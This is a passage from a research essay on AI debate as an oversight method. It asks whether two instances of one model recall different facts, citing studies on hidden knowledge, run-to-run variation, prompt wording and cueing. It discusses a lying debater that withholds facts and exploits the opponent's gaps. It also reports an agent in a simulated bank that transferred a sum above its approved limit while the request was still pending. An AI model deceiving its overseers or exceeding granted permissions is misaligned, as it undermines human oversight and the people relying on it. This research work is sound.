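Bob cannot use the probe, however. Researchers built it using questions whose answers they already knew, and a debater has only the text it can generate. A fact that only a probe can detect is therefore outside both debaters' accessible knowledge. The second scoring method is closer to what Bob can do, since he can ask himself whether a proposed answer is true. In every setting, it ranked answers better than the model's probability of producing them did, which suggests that an instance can often recognise an answer it would rarely give.

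There is some dispute about how much of this knowledge is hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.89, because its preference for "yes" was weaker when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% and didn't require looking inside the model.

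Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what others call hidden knowledge comes from a misplaced cut-off. That cannot explain the result in *Inside-Out*, which compares rankings, because moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking. A bigger problem for that result is their finding that, when models answer open questions, simple features of the answer's text can predict whether it is correct as well as a probe can. A probe may therefore have learned what correct answers tend to look like. I take the 40% as evidence that small models store more than they express, not as an estimate of the gap in much larger models, which Gekhman and colleagues did not test because of the cost.

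### How written reasoning helps recall

Reasoning clearly helps a model with a mathematical problem, but it is less obvious why it should help the model remember a king's name, since there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The weights are the same in both settings, so any difference comes from what the model writes before it answers.

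Researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions that a model answered correctly at least once. Reasoning raised this number for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Reasoning therefore brings out facts that a model rarely or never produces when it answers directly, in addition to making likely answers more likely.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The repeated sentence carries no information, so the model must be using the extra tokens to continue its search internally. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler was about 2,000 tokens long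 and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real reasoning.

The rest comes from related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement containing the answer and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off. It still named Birendra, but when they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across the test questions, short lists of this kind recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

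The same process can mislead a model, because it may invent some of the facts it writes down. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of runs whose facts were all correct ended in a correct answer, against 26.4% of runs with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which would explain some of the difference. But even on the same question, runs with false facts tended to do worse than other runs.

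Reasoning seems mostly to help models trained to reason find facts they have already encoded. Calderon and colleagues tested whether it instead leads a model to make more varied guesses, one of which happens to be right. Varied guesses would make a model's answers less consistent, but the models trained to reason became correct more consistently. Reasoning also recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, a much smaller share than for encoded facts. The Gemma models, which were not trained to reason and were only prompted to think step by step, became more likely to give the right answer at least once but less likely to give it reliably.

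Models may also be poor at choosing what to write when trying to remember something. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models recall stored facts better when a prompt tells them to think step by step. Further training on factual questions also improved their recall. Training in debate might do the same for Bob, since it rewards him for recalling facts that expose a lie, but Ma and Hewitt did not study debaters.

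Reasoning lets both Alice and Bob recall more of what the weights store, which should reduce the number of facts that only one of them can use. But it can also create differences, because they write separate notes. If Alice happens to list the kings in order while Bob writes down something false about the dynasty, she may recall the tenth king and he may not. If Alice then used the list in a speech, it would help Bob by putting the list in his context too.

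### Information for a purpose

Philosophers described a similar problem in human minds before anyone measured it in language models. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that we must specify both what information someone has and under what conditions they can access it.

Elga and Rayo compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which lists the same entries in order of number. The two contain the same information, but only the second lets a reader quickly find out whose number 545-3899 is. Memory can be like this too. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he cannot say.

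Jack can answer only one of the two questions, but saying that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H implies that he can answer both, and denying it implies that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe his state of mind with an access table, which lists the information available to him under each condition. Here is such a table for an imaginary model that has stored the fact about Oasis but has trouble with the reverse question.

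| Condition | What the model can access |
|---|---|
| A passage about Oasis that stops before the club's name | The Boardwalk |
| "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | The Boardwalk |
| "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" | Nothing relevant |
| The same question, with four bands to choose from | Oasis |
| The same question, after written reasoning | Oasis |

Under the definitions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the model encodes the fact because the first row of the table has the right entry, but it does not know the fact without reasoning because the third row is empty. Elga and Rayo would probably find the first standard too weak for belief and the second too strict. They deny that being able to access something under some condition is enough to believe it, and suggest that a person must show enough of the behaviour we would expect from someone with that belief.

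The table also makes it clearer what two instances of one model have in common. The weights determine what the model can access under each condition, so Alice and Bob share a single table. But they may be in different rows of it, because their contexts differ. Asking whether they "have the same knowledge" is then ambiguous between the whole table, which is the same for both, and the row each is in, which may not be. (For a language model, each row should really give probabilities, since an instance draws its tokens at random.)

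The same account covers derivation. Most English speakers know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, yet have to think when asked for a word ending in "mt". Elga and Rayo argue that when the answer comes, information the speakers already had becomes available for a new purpose, and they learn nothing new about English. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) extend this to reasoning in general. In their theory, a mind has a separate set of degrees of belief for each condition, and further obvious consequences become available as its attention shifts. An instance that writes notes changes its own condition with every line, so what it can access may change too.

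Access tables are limited as explanations because they do not show the mechanism. The third row could be empty because a reverse entry is missing or because the search for it fails. Tables can also become too detailed. If every small change of prompt needed its own row, the table would list a model's behaviour without explaining it.

There is evidence that capable models are not that fragmented. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions that depended on the same unknown, including how probable it was, whether to accept a bet on it and what to do about it. They then used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief for each case,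 and used that to predict the other answers. These predictions put the answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time for the most capable models, while weaker models were less predictable.

That result is evidence against the idea that every prompt brings out a different opinion. It is weaker evidence about recall, because the prompts described each case in full and the models mostly had to judge the evidence they were given. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief shifts noticeably as a single instance reasons, so two instances that reason separately could reach different beliefs about the same case.

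### Gaps that both debaters share

Because a model can store a fact but fail to recall it, Alice could recall a fact that Bob cannot, but this does not show that she does. GPT-5 failed to recall 12.2% of the facts in the Wikipedia test even with written reasoning, though it had encoded them. If a debate depends on one of these facts and neither Alice nor Bob can recall it under their own prompts, neither has an advantage, just as if the model had never stored the fact.

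A shared gap can still ruin the debate. Alice may say something false, by mistake or because it suits her argument, and Bob will be unable to correct her. Because both lack the same fact, measures against unequal knowledge would not help. Bob would not find the fact in Alice's notes, and neither would learn it by swapping sides.

Both debaters probably share many recall failures. Obscure facts are hard for any instance of a model to recall because the difficulty comes from the weights and the training text. A fact the model learned in one direction is also hard for both debaters to recall if both have to start from the other end. Alice and Bob can differ in recall only on facts that come out in some runs but not others, or under one debater's prompt but not the other's.

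A model's average recall does not show how many facts one instance will recall and another will miss. Suppose a model answers half of 100 questions correctly. If every instance gets the same 50 right, two instances never differ in what they can recall. If each instance independently has an even chance on every question, two instances will differ on about 50 of them. The tests in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* do not distinguish well between these cases, because a model passes a question whether five or all eight of its eight answers are correct.

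## How much chance separates two instances given the same prompt

Suppose Alice and Bob receive the same prompt and the same computing budget. They then differ only in the random draws that pick each token. Real debaters' prompts always differ because they name different sides, but this case isolates the effect of chance.

### The arithmetic of two draws

Let p be the probability that an instance of the model answers a particular question correctly. If the two sets of draws are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

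- Both debaters have the answer, with probability p².
- Only Alice has it, with probability p(1 − p).
- Only Bob has it, with probability p(1 − p).
- Neither has it, with probability (1 − p)².

If p = 0.8, the probabilities are 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%.

If two instances, Alice and Bob, each independently produce the right answer with probability p, the chance that exactly one of them does is 2p(1 − p). This chance, called discordance, is highest at p = 0.5, where it is one half, and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The chance that Alice has the answer and Bob lacks it is half the discordance, so it is never more than one quarter.

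A model's accuracy is the average of p over many questions, and it does not fix the average discordance. In the earlier example of a model that answers half of 100 questions correctly, discordance is 50% if p = 0.5 on every question, and zero if p = 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. In general,

average discordance = 2 × (a − b),

where a is the accuracy and b is the average of p², the chance that two instances are both right. For a given accuracy, the result can be anything from zero to 2a(1 − a). A benchmark score therefore gives only a ceiling. For a model that scores 90%, the ceiling is 18%.

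All this assumes that p stays the same from one run to the next. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports a test of this in which one model attempted the same problems in five separate sessions. Its success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by hardly more than chance would explain.

### How often current models split

Researchers seldom report discordance, but anyone can calculate it from repeated runs on the same questions. For each question, it is the share of pairs of runs in which one run is right and the other wrong. With three runs, a question with one or two right answers has two such pairs out of three, so the average discordance is two-thirds of the share of questions with mixed results.

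Four sets of results from 2026 allow this calculation. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions and put each to two models three times. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested whether models can work out cause and effect from data. It reports how many of 34 right-or-wrong tasks each model passed at least once in three runs, and how many it passed in all three. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) had models design pieces of DNA for 15 experiments, with five attempts at each. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 50 tasks in a simulated bank, such as reconciling accounts and making payments. The last column of the table is calculated from these published results, and none of the four papers reports it.

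| Task | Source | Model | Accuracy | Discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Stump and colleagues | GPT-5.5 Pro | 79% | 13% |
| Research mathematics | Stump and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think | 47% | 11% |
| Cause and effect | Leban and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 4% |
| Cause and effect | Leban and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 16% |
| DNA design | Sivakumar and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 19% |
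| Banking, one instruction | Rupawalla | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 19% |
| Banking, one instruction | Rupawalla | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 22% |
| Banking, conversation | Rupawalla | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 29% |
| Banking, conversation | Rupawalla | GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 12% |

These estimates are rough because they come from small numbers of tasks, but they show that two instances of a strong model commonly get different results on about a tenth to a third of difficult tasks.

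The last two rows show that discordance can differ widely at nearly the same accuracy. Opus and Sol succeeded about equally often on the 25 banking tasks that involved a conversation. But Sol passed five of them in all eight attempts, failed 11 in all eight, and had mixed results on nine, while Opus had mixed results on 16. Two instances of Opus would split more than twice as often as two instances of Sol. Some of this variation comes from another AI, which played the bank employee they were talking to and gave different replies in different attempts. On the single-instruction tasks, which had no such conversation, Sol's discordance was slightly higher than Opus's.

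In one of Rupawalla's cases, Gemini 4 Argon acted differently across attempts. It had permission to transfer $43,650 and had asked to raise the limit to $51,800. In one attempt, it read that the request was still pending and transferred the larger sum anyway. In another, it waited for approval before transferring the same amount.

Yes-or-no questions are simpler, because if two instances disagree, exactly one is right. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed artificial data to decide whether financial returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. A much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 45% of the samples with no real effect and 15% of those with a weak one. This implies that two of its runs disagreed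 about 47% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

There is less evidence on factual questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. Models with two to eight billion weights typically answered 50–80% of the questions consistently, and models with 50 to 80 billion were much more consistent. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) covers newer systems built to choose between options. The least consistent of them picked the same option in all three runs on 92% of the questions, so its discordance was at most about 5%. But these tests measure recognition, and specialised systems may be more consistent than a general model that writes out its reasoning.

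Bob usually needs to recall an answer without being given options. The small models in *Inside-Out* got 56% of the questions wrong on all 1,000 attempts, so two instances would almost never differ in whether they got those questions right. Even if each instance had exactly a 50% chance of getting each of the other questions right, one would be right and the other wrong on only 22% of all questions.

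### What more attempts change

An instance with a large computing budget can try a question several times in its notes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, an instance's chance of succeeding at least once is 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and 99% with 50. If p = 0, the chance is zero for any number of attempts.

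Extra attempts can help a model solve many more problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model of that period solved 15.9% of a set of software problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Current models also gained from repeated attempts in the Leipzig mathematics tests. GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of its runs but solved 75 of the 100 questions at least once in 20 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% of its runs and solved 44 questions. Some of the failed runs produced no answer, so part of the gain came from giving the models another chance to finish.

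Weaker models often gain more from repeated attempts because they have more room to improve. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 72.8% of one set with a single attempt and on 92.0% with 32. A much smaller model, Tmax-9B, rose from 55.1% to 84.0%, so it did better with many attempts than GLM-5.2 did with one. Stump and colleagues saw something similar in September 2026, when newer models tried each of the mathematics questions once. All of them failed the same four questions, but older models had already solved two of those when given 20 attempts.

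The formula also helps show how much p varies between questions. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), which tests models on finding obscure facts with a search tool, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9.3% with one attempt. If p were 0.093 on every question, 16 attempts would have reached about 79%. The model reached 38.3%, because it had almost no chance on many questions and a good chance on others. Most benchmarks have this pattern, which keeps discordance well below its maximum.

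Sometimes the spread between attempts changes which model looks best. Sivakumar and colleagues tested models on a separate set of 50 tasks that involved planning the laboratory steps for making a piece of DNA. With one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol, 19.0% to 16.4%. With ten attempts, Sol led 66% to 58%, because Opus's successes were concentrated on fewer tasks.

Failures at p = 0 are of a different kind. One of the DNA design tasks asked for the smallest set of constructs that could settle a discrepancy between experiments. Four were enough, and Opus passed all five times. GPT-6 Astra designed eight every time and always failed. A second instance of Astra would presumably have made the same mistake, so neither could have corrected the other.

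On hard questions, extra attempts can at first make Alice and Bob more likely to differ, before further attempts bring them closer together. Suppose each debater makes n attempts and recognises the right answer if it comes up. The table gives their discordance, the chance that only one of them finds the right answer.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
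| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 30% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 45% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2% | 0% |

Both debaters nearly always fail a very hard question when they get only one attempt. If they get 50 attempts each, both have a reasonable chance, so often only one of them succeeds. A larger computing budget can therefore increase the difference between debaters on the hardest questions while reducing it on easier ones.

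The debaters also have to recognise the right answer among their attempts. In *LoHoSearch*, at least one of 16 attempts was right on 38.3% of questions, but picking the answer in which the model was most confident gave the right answer on only 24.6%. Picking the most common answer did worse still, and this method can even be less accurate than a single attempt. If an instance gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 25 attempts will be right only about 15% of the time. Discordance falls from 48% to 26%, but only because Alice and Bob more often agree on the wrong answer.

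### When random sampling is switched off

The Feynman test described earlier showed that runs can differ even at temperature zero. (Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking each token.)

The underlying cause is that computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. Thinking Machines gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

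When a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, the 0.1 is too small to register and disappears, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the software splits this work among the parts of a chip. The split depends on how many users' requests the server is handling at that moment, so a busier server may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total.

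The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one comes first. Thinking Machines showed that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many people had blamed, plays essentially no part when a model generates text. If the server handles exactly the same set of requests again, it gives the same output. Rewriting the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests made all 1,000 runs of the Feynman test identical.

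Small differences like these may affect an answer's correctness as well as its wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of several research and customer-service tasks, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. All the models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in another. Rounding is probably only part of the reason, because newer reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, and web pages or simulated customers can also vary between runs.

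Perfectly repeatable software would reduce discordance to zero for identical prompts, but it would not add to the model's knowledge. On each question, p would become either 0 or 1, so Alice and Bob would always both be right or both be wrong. They would both fail some questions that only one of them would otherwise have failed.

### Recalling and deriving

A long derivation has more steps at which chance can change the result than a short answer does. Suppose an instance has to get every step right and has a 99% chance of success on each. With one step, discordance (one instance succeeding and the other failing) is 2%. With ten steps, the instance succeeds 90% of the time and discordance is 17%. With 70 steps, it succeeds about half the time and discordance reaches its maximum of 50%. With 300 steps, discordance falls to 9% because both instances nearly always fail.

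Real reasoning is more forgiving than this, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, or reach the same answer by a different route. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in different orders. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and they suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Two more capable debaters may therefore reason less alike, even if both are right more often.

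Chance has less effect when instances answer directly from memory. If the model strongly favours one name, nearly every instance will give that name. Written reasoning makes recall more like a derivation, so two instances that write different notes can reach different answers, as in the example of the kings of Nepal.

Whether reasoning before answering increases discordance depends on how reliably it leads to the right answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that never recalls where Oasis first played when it answers directly, but gets it right in two of eight answers after reasoning. That model's discordance on the question would rise from zero to about 38%. If reasoning led to the right answer every time, discordance would stay at zero. The models trained to reason became more consistently correct, which is closer to the second case. For single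 facts, then, reasoning probably does more to help both debaters recall the fact than to create differences between them. There is less reason to expect this for a long technical argument.

### What luck does to a debate

Unequal luck explains a larger share of Bob's failures on questions that the model usually gets right. Bob lacks the answer with probability 1 − p, and when he does, Alice has it with probability p. On a hard question with p = 0.1, he lacks the answer 90% of the time, and Alice also lacks it in 90% of those cases. On an easy question with p = 0.9, he lacks it only 10% of the time, but Alice has it in 90% of those cases.

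In the mathematics results, GPT-5.5 Pro failed in 21% of its runs. When one instance failed, a second instance had the right answer about 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, Bob would not have found the answer in Alice's notes.

Before the draws, chance favours neither debater. Alice is as likely as Bob to be the one who comes up short, and over the many debates in a training run their luck should even out. It makes the training signal noisier without rewarding lies as such. (A liar who picks a subject on which p is low gains an advantage, but it comes from the choice and not from luck.)

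In a single debate, the judge sees one run of each debater, not the average over many runs. Suppose Alice is lying and Bob needs one fact to expose her. If Bob has that fact with probability p = 0.8, he will lack it in one debate in five, and he can't expose her in those debates even though he would have had the fact in most other runs.

Running the debate again with fresh instances can make up for this kind of bad luck. With p = 0.8, at least one of three Bobs will have the fact 99.2% of the time. The judge must still be able to tell that his refutation is sound. Rerunning the debate doesn't help when p = 0, because every new Bob will be missing the same fact.

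## How wording and context change what an instance can recall

In a real debate, Alice and Bob differ in their contexts as well as by chance. How much the difference in context changes what each can recall depends on which parts of the context affect recall.

### Paraphrase, format and language

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only a prompt's layout, such as its punctuation, capital letters and numbering, can change a language model's accuracy. When they tried ten equivalent layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 percentage points. For one model, LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between layouts.

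Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from poor grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the same questions using 12 prompt templates. With a common automatic scoring method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model graded the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

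Individual answers still changed. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of 300 questions, and for 27% of them at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The published agreement scores imply that two templates picked at random would produce one right and one wrong answer on about 4–9% of the questions. For the hardest set, graduate-level science, the range is 8–16%.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern when they paraphrased the questions themselves. They checked that each paraphrase kept the question's meaning and tested 13 models with random sampling switched off. On a set of obscure factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly with the original wording. Its most common result across all the wordings was correct for 38.4%, but the two results differed on 13.9% of the questions. In some of these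 cases, a wrong answer changed to no answer, which the graders labelled separately as "not attempted". On school mathematics problems, the results differed on only 3.1%.

This helps explain an apparently conflicting result in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where phrasing seemed to make no difference. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in formal language close to Wikipedia's and again in everyday language, so that "three former members of Friends Again" became "three guys from Friends Again". None of their 104 statistical tests, which covered 13 models with and without written reasoning, showed a significant effect.

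But each test compared only the overall scores for the two phrasings, not the results for individual facts. Suppose a model recalls facts 1–70 out of 100 with formal wording and facts 16–85 with everyday wording. It scores 70% both times, so the test shows no difference, even though the result changed for 30 facts. The tests therefore show that neither phrasing was better overall, but a debater might still miss a particular fact because of the question's wording.

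Changing the prompt sometimes has little effect on a strong reasoning model's answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three very different prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Even if it made its mistakes on different questions each time, its answers under any two prompts would differ on at most 2.8% of the questions. The test supplies the information needed for each answer, however, so it measures reasoning much more than recall.

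Reviews can make the problem look worse than it now is. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes models as highly sensitive to wording, but its most striking figures are the 76-point gap from 2023 and a 45-point gap for another Llama 2 model. Chance accounts for some of the changes that researchers attribute to wording. Runs can still differ with random sampling switched off, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found.

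There is clearer evidence from small models that wording can block access to a stored fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a model in two stages:

1. One copy learned the capitals of invented countries only from statements such as "The capital of A is B". The other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands.
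2. Both copies then learned a new set of capitals, from statements alone.

Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly all the new countries. Given "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the first copy was never right and the second was right 97.7% of the time. The first copy had still stored the facts. Its accuracy rose from zero to 96.3% when Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state produced by the familiar wording.

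Large models are trained on far more ways of asking for a fact, so they are probably more like the second copy. But even that copy answered correctly only 16.5% of the time when the prompt was "X's capital is".

Language makes a large difference too. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested models on a set of questions available in seven languages. Llama 3.1 70B answered 52.4% correctly in English, 47.7% in Spanish and 28.4% in Arabic. (The sets were not quite identical, because these figures leave out answers that are a single token long, and token lengths vary by language.)

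Alice and Bob usually read the question in the same words and the same language, so if the wording keeps one of them from recalling a fact, it will probably do the same to the other. Asking a debater to restate the question before answering may help a little. When Faghih and colleagues tried this, GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%. GPT-3.5's rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer much less often.

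### Long transcripts, misleading passages and private material

A debater's context contains much more than the question, especially late in a long debate. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested models on olympiad mathematics problems, presented either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare. With the extract, gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as much reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was much less affected. Its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on the mathematics and did not fall on the science.

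The models mostly cut back on checking. In a closer analysis of one model, the extract shortened the reasoning before the first proposed answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues also took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. With the same reasoning up to that point, the model stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when they added 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Less checking is a particular concern for Bob, whose job is to check Alice's argument.

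Longer input can also reduce a model's accuracy even when it has no trouble finding the relevant passage. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models could repeat all the evidence they needed, but their accuracy still fell by 14–85% as the input grew.

A model's own earlier replies can also make it worse at solving problems. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 48 mathematics problems piece by piece, either keeping the model's replies to earlier pieces in the context or including only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its replies and 43 without them. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, solved 3 with its replies and 17 without them. Llama 4 Scout also did worse with its replies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

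Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations in which models had to track things like budgets and stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, while the replies remained much more coherent than accurate. These are small or older models, and stronger ones may recover better. The experiments also do not show why keeping earlier replies lowered accuracy. If the cause is that models build on their own mistakes, a shared transcript could affect two debaters differently. Bob might keep building on a mistake from his first speech, whereas Alice would read it as her opponent's claim.

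A model can repeat false text from its context instead of a fact it would otherwise recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models with passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. Four followed the passage about 94–100% of the time, even on facts they had been fairly certain of. These tests did not prompt the models to recall what they already knew.

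There is less agreement about irrelevant text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight*, but not when the question follows a passage about medieval poetry. It cites a 2024 study of six models in which similar failures occurred in over 60% of cases. Jang and colleagues, however, found that a short unrelated passage did not change which requests worked. The results may differ because a chatbot may treat a passage before a question as the source it should use, while the small models Jang and colleagues tested only completed sentences.

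Alice and Bob read the same transcript, so a long or misleading one does not by itself make their knowledge differ, though it may make both worse at finding errors. Larger differences arise when each debater has its own search results, files, memories or private reasoning.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a drug works. Alice's search finds a notice retracting the main trial, and Bob's finds only the original paper. Bob may then defend the trial in good faith. His weights might store the fact that the trial was retracted, but the paper in his context makes him less likely to recall it.

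What a debater retrieves from memory matters in the same way. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) compared ways of giving a model a patient's medical history. Two methods that supplied less than the full history generally did better than supplying all of it or only the latest part, but the best method varied with the question and the model. Two debaters with the same records could therefore reach different answers if their memory systems retrieved different parts.

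Giving both debaters the same documents would remove much of this difference. Private reasoning is harder to equalise, because each debater writes its own.

### The opponent's words as a cue

Hearing the other side can also help a debater recall something. Before Alice speaks, Bob has to come up with the relevant facts himself. Once she has made a claim, he can judge whether it is true, which is closer to recognition than to recall. Models can often recognise an answer they fail to produce, as they do with reversed facts.

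Even a wrong answer can be a cue, as the wrong band was in the Oasis example. If Alice says that London hosted the 1900 Olympics, Bob may not recall that Paris did, but he may recall that London first hosted the Games in 1908, which is enough to contradict her.

If Alice instead says something true that Bob had failed to recall, he gets the fact directly from her. When the organisers assign the two answers, both debaters see the correct answer from the start, so they only have to recall the facts that support it.

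Sok and colleagues asked 16 open models factual questions, then asked again with the first token of the correct answer already in place at the start of the model's reply. Excluding questions whose whole answer was a single token, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40–50% for all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them.

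A first token also gives away information. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore tested two Llama models without the cue, letting them reason in writing and try each question 16 times. The smaller model reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors the cue had corrected, and the larger one for 62%.

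They also ran what they call a crossed-cue control.

1. They took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's own leading candidates.
2. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities.
3. They tried each question with its own first token and with its partner's, which could not begin a correct answer.
4. They compared cases in which the model had originally considered the two tokens about equally likely, and measured how confidently it continued from each.

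If the cue only narrowed down the possible answers, the model should continue from either token with similar confidence. The four models tested were more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Using this confidence to choose between the two answers raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 15.3% to 25.3%, but the larger one's only from 26.9% to 29.5%. The models therefore recognised some correct beginnings, but not reliably.

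The setup in *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a debate, because one model writes facts for another to read. The answering model received a question and a short list of related facts that was too incomplete to answer it. A second model, the cue-writer, added facts that might link the others. The answering model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

With the added facts, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three question sets rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. A grading model judged that more than 80% of the cue-writer's additions could not have been derived from the list, so those additions presumably came from the cue-writer's weights. Some additions may have contained the answer itself, in which case the answering model didn't have to recall anything.

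The cue-writer started as a copy of the answering model, but Ying and colleagues then trained it by rewarding it when the answering model succeeded. This training seems to have been essential. On one set of questions, the answering model scored 27.2% with no added facts and 33.1% with facts from the trained cue-writer. Facts from an untrained copy, which had exactly the same weights as the answering model, raised the score only to 27.6%.

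Debate, by contrast, rewards Alice for winning, so she learns to mention facts that help her side and leave out those that would help Bob. Her speeches could still remind him of many facts, because she has to be specific to persuade the judge. Differences caused by luck therefore matter less, since both can use a fact that only she recalled once she states it. But her speeches don't help him recall the facts she keeps to herself.

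### When a false claim misleads

A false claim may also make Bob forget something he would have recalled without it. Let p be the chance that he can recall a relevant fact before Alice speaks. Let r be the chance that her claim brings the fact back if he could not recall it, and m the chance that it misleads him if he could. After she speaks, his chance of having the fact is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)r.

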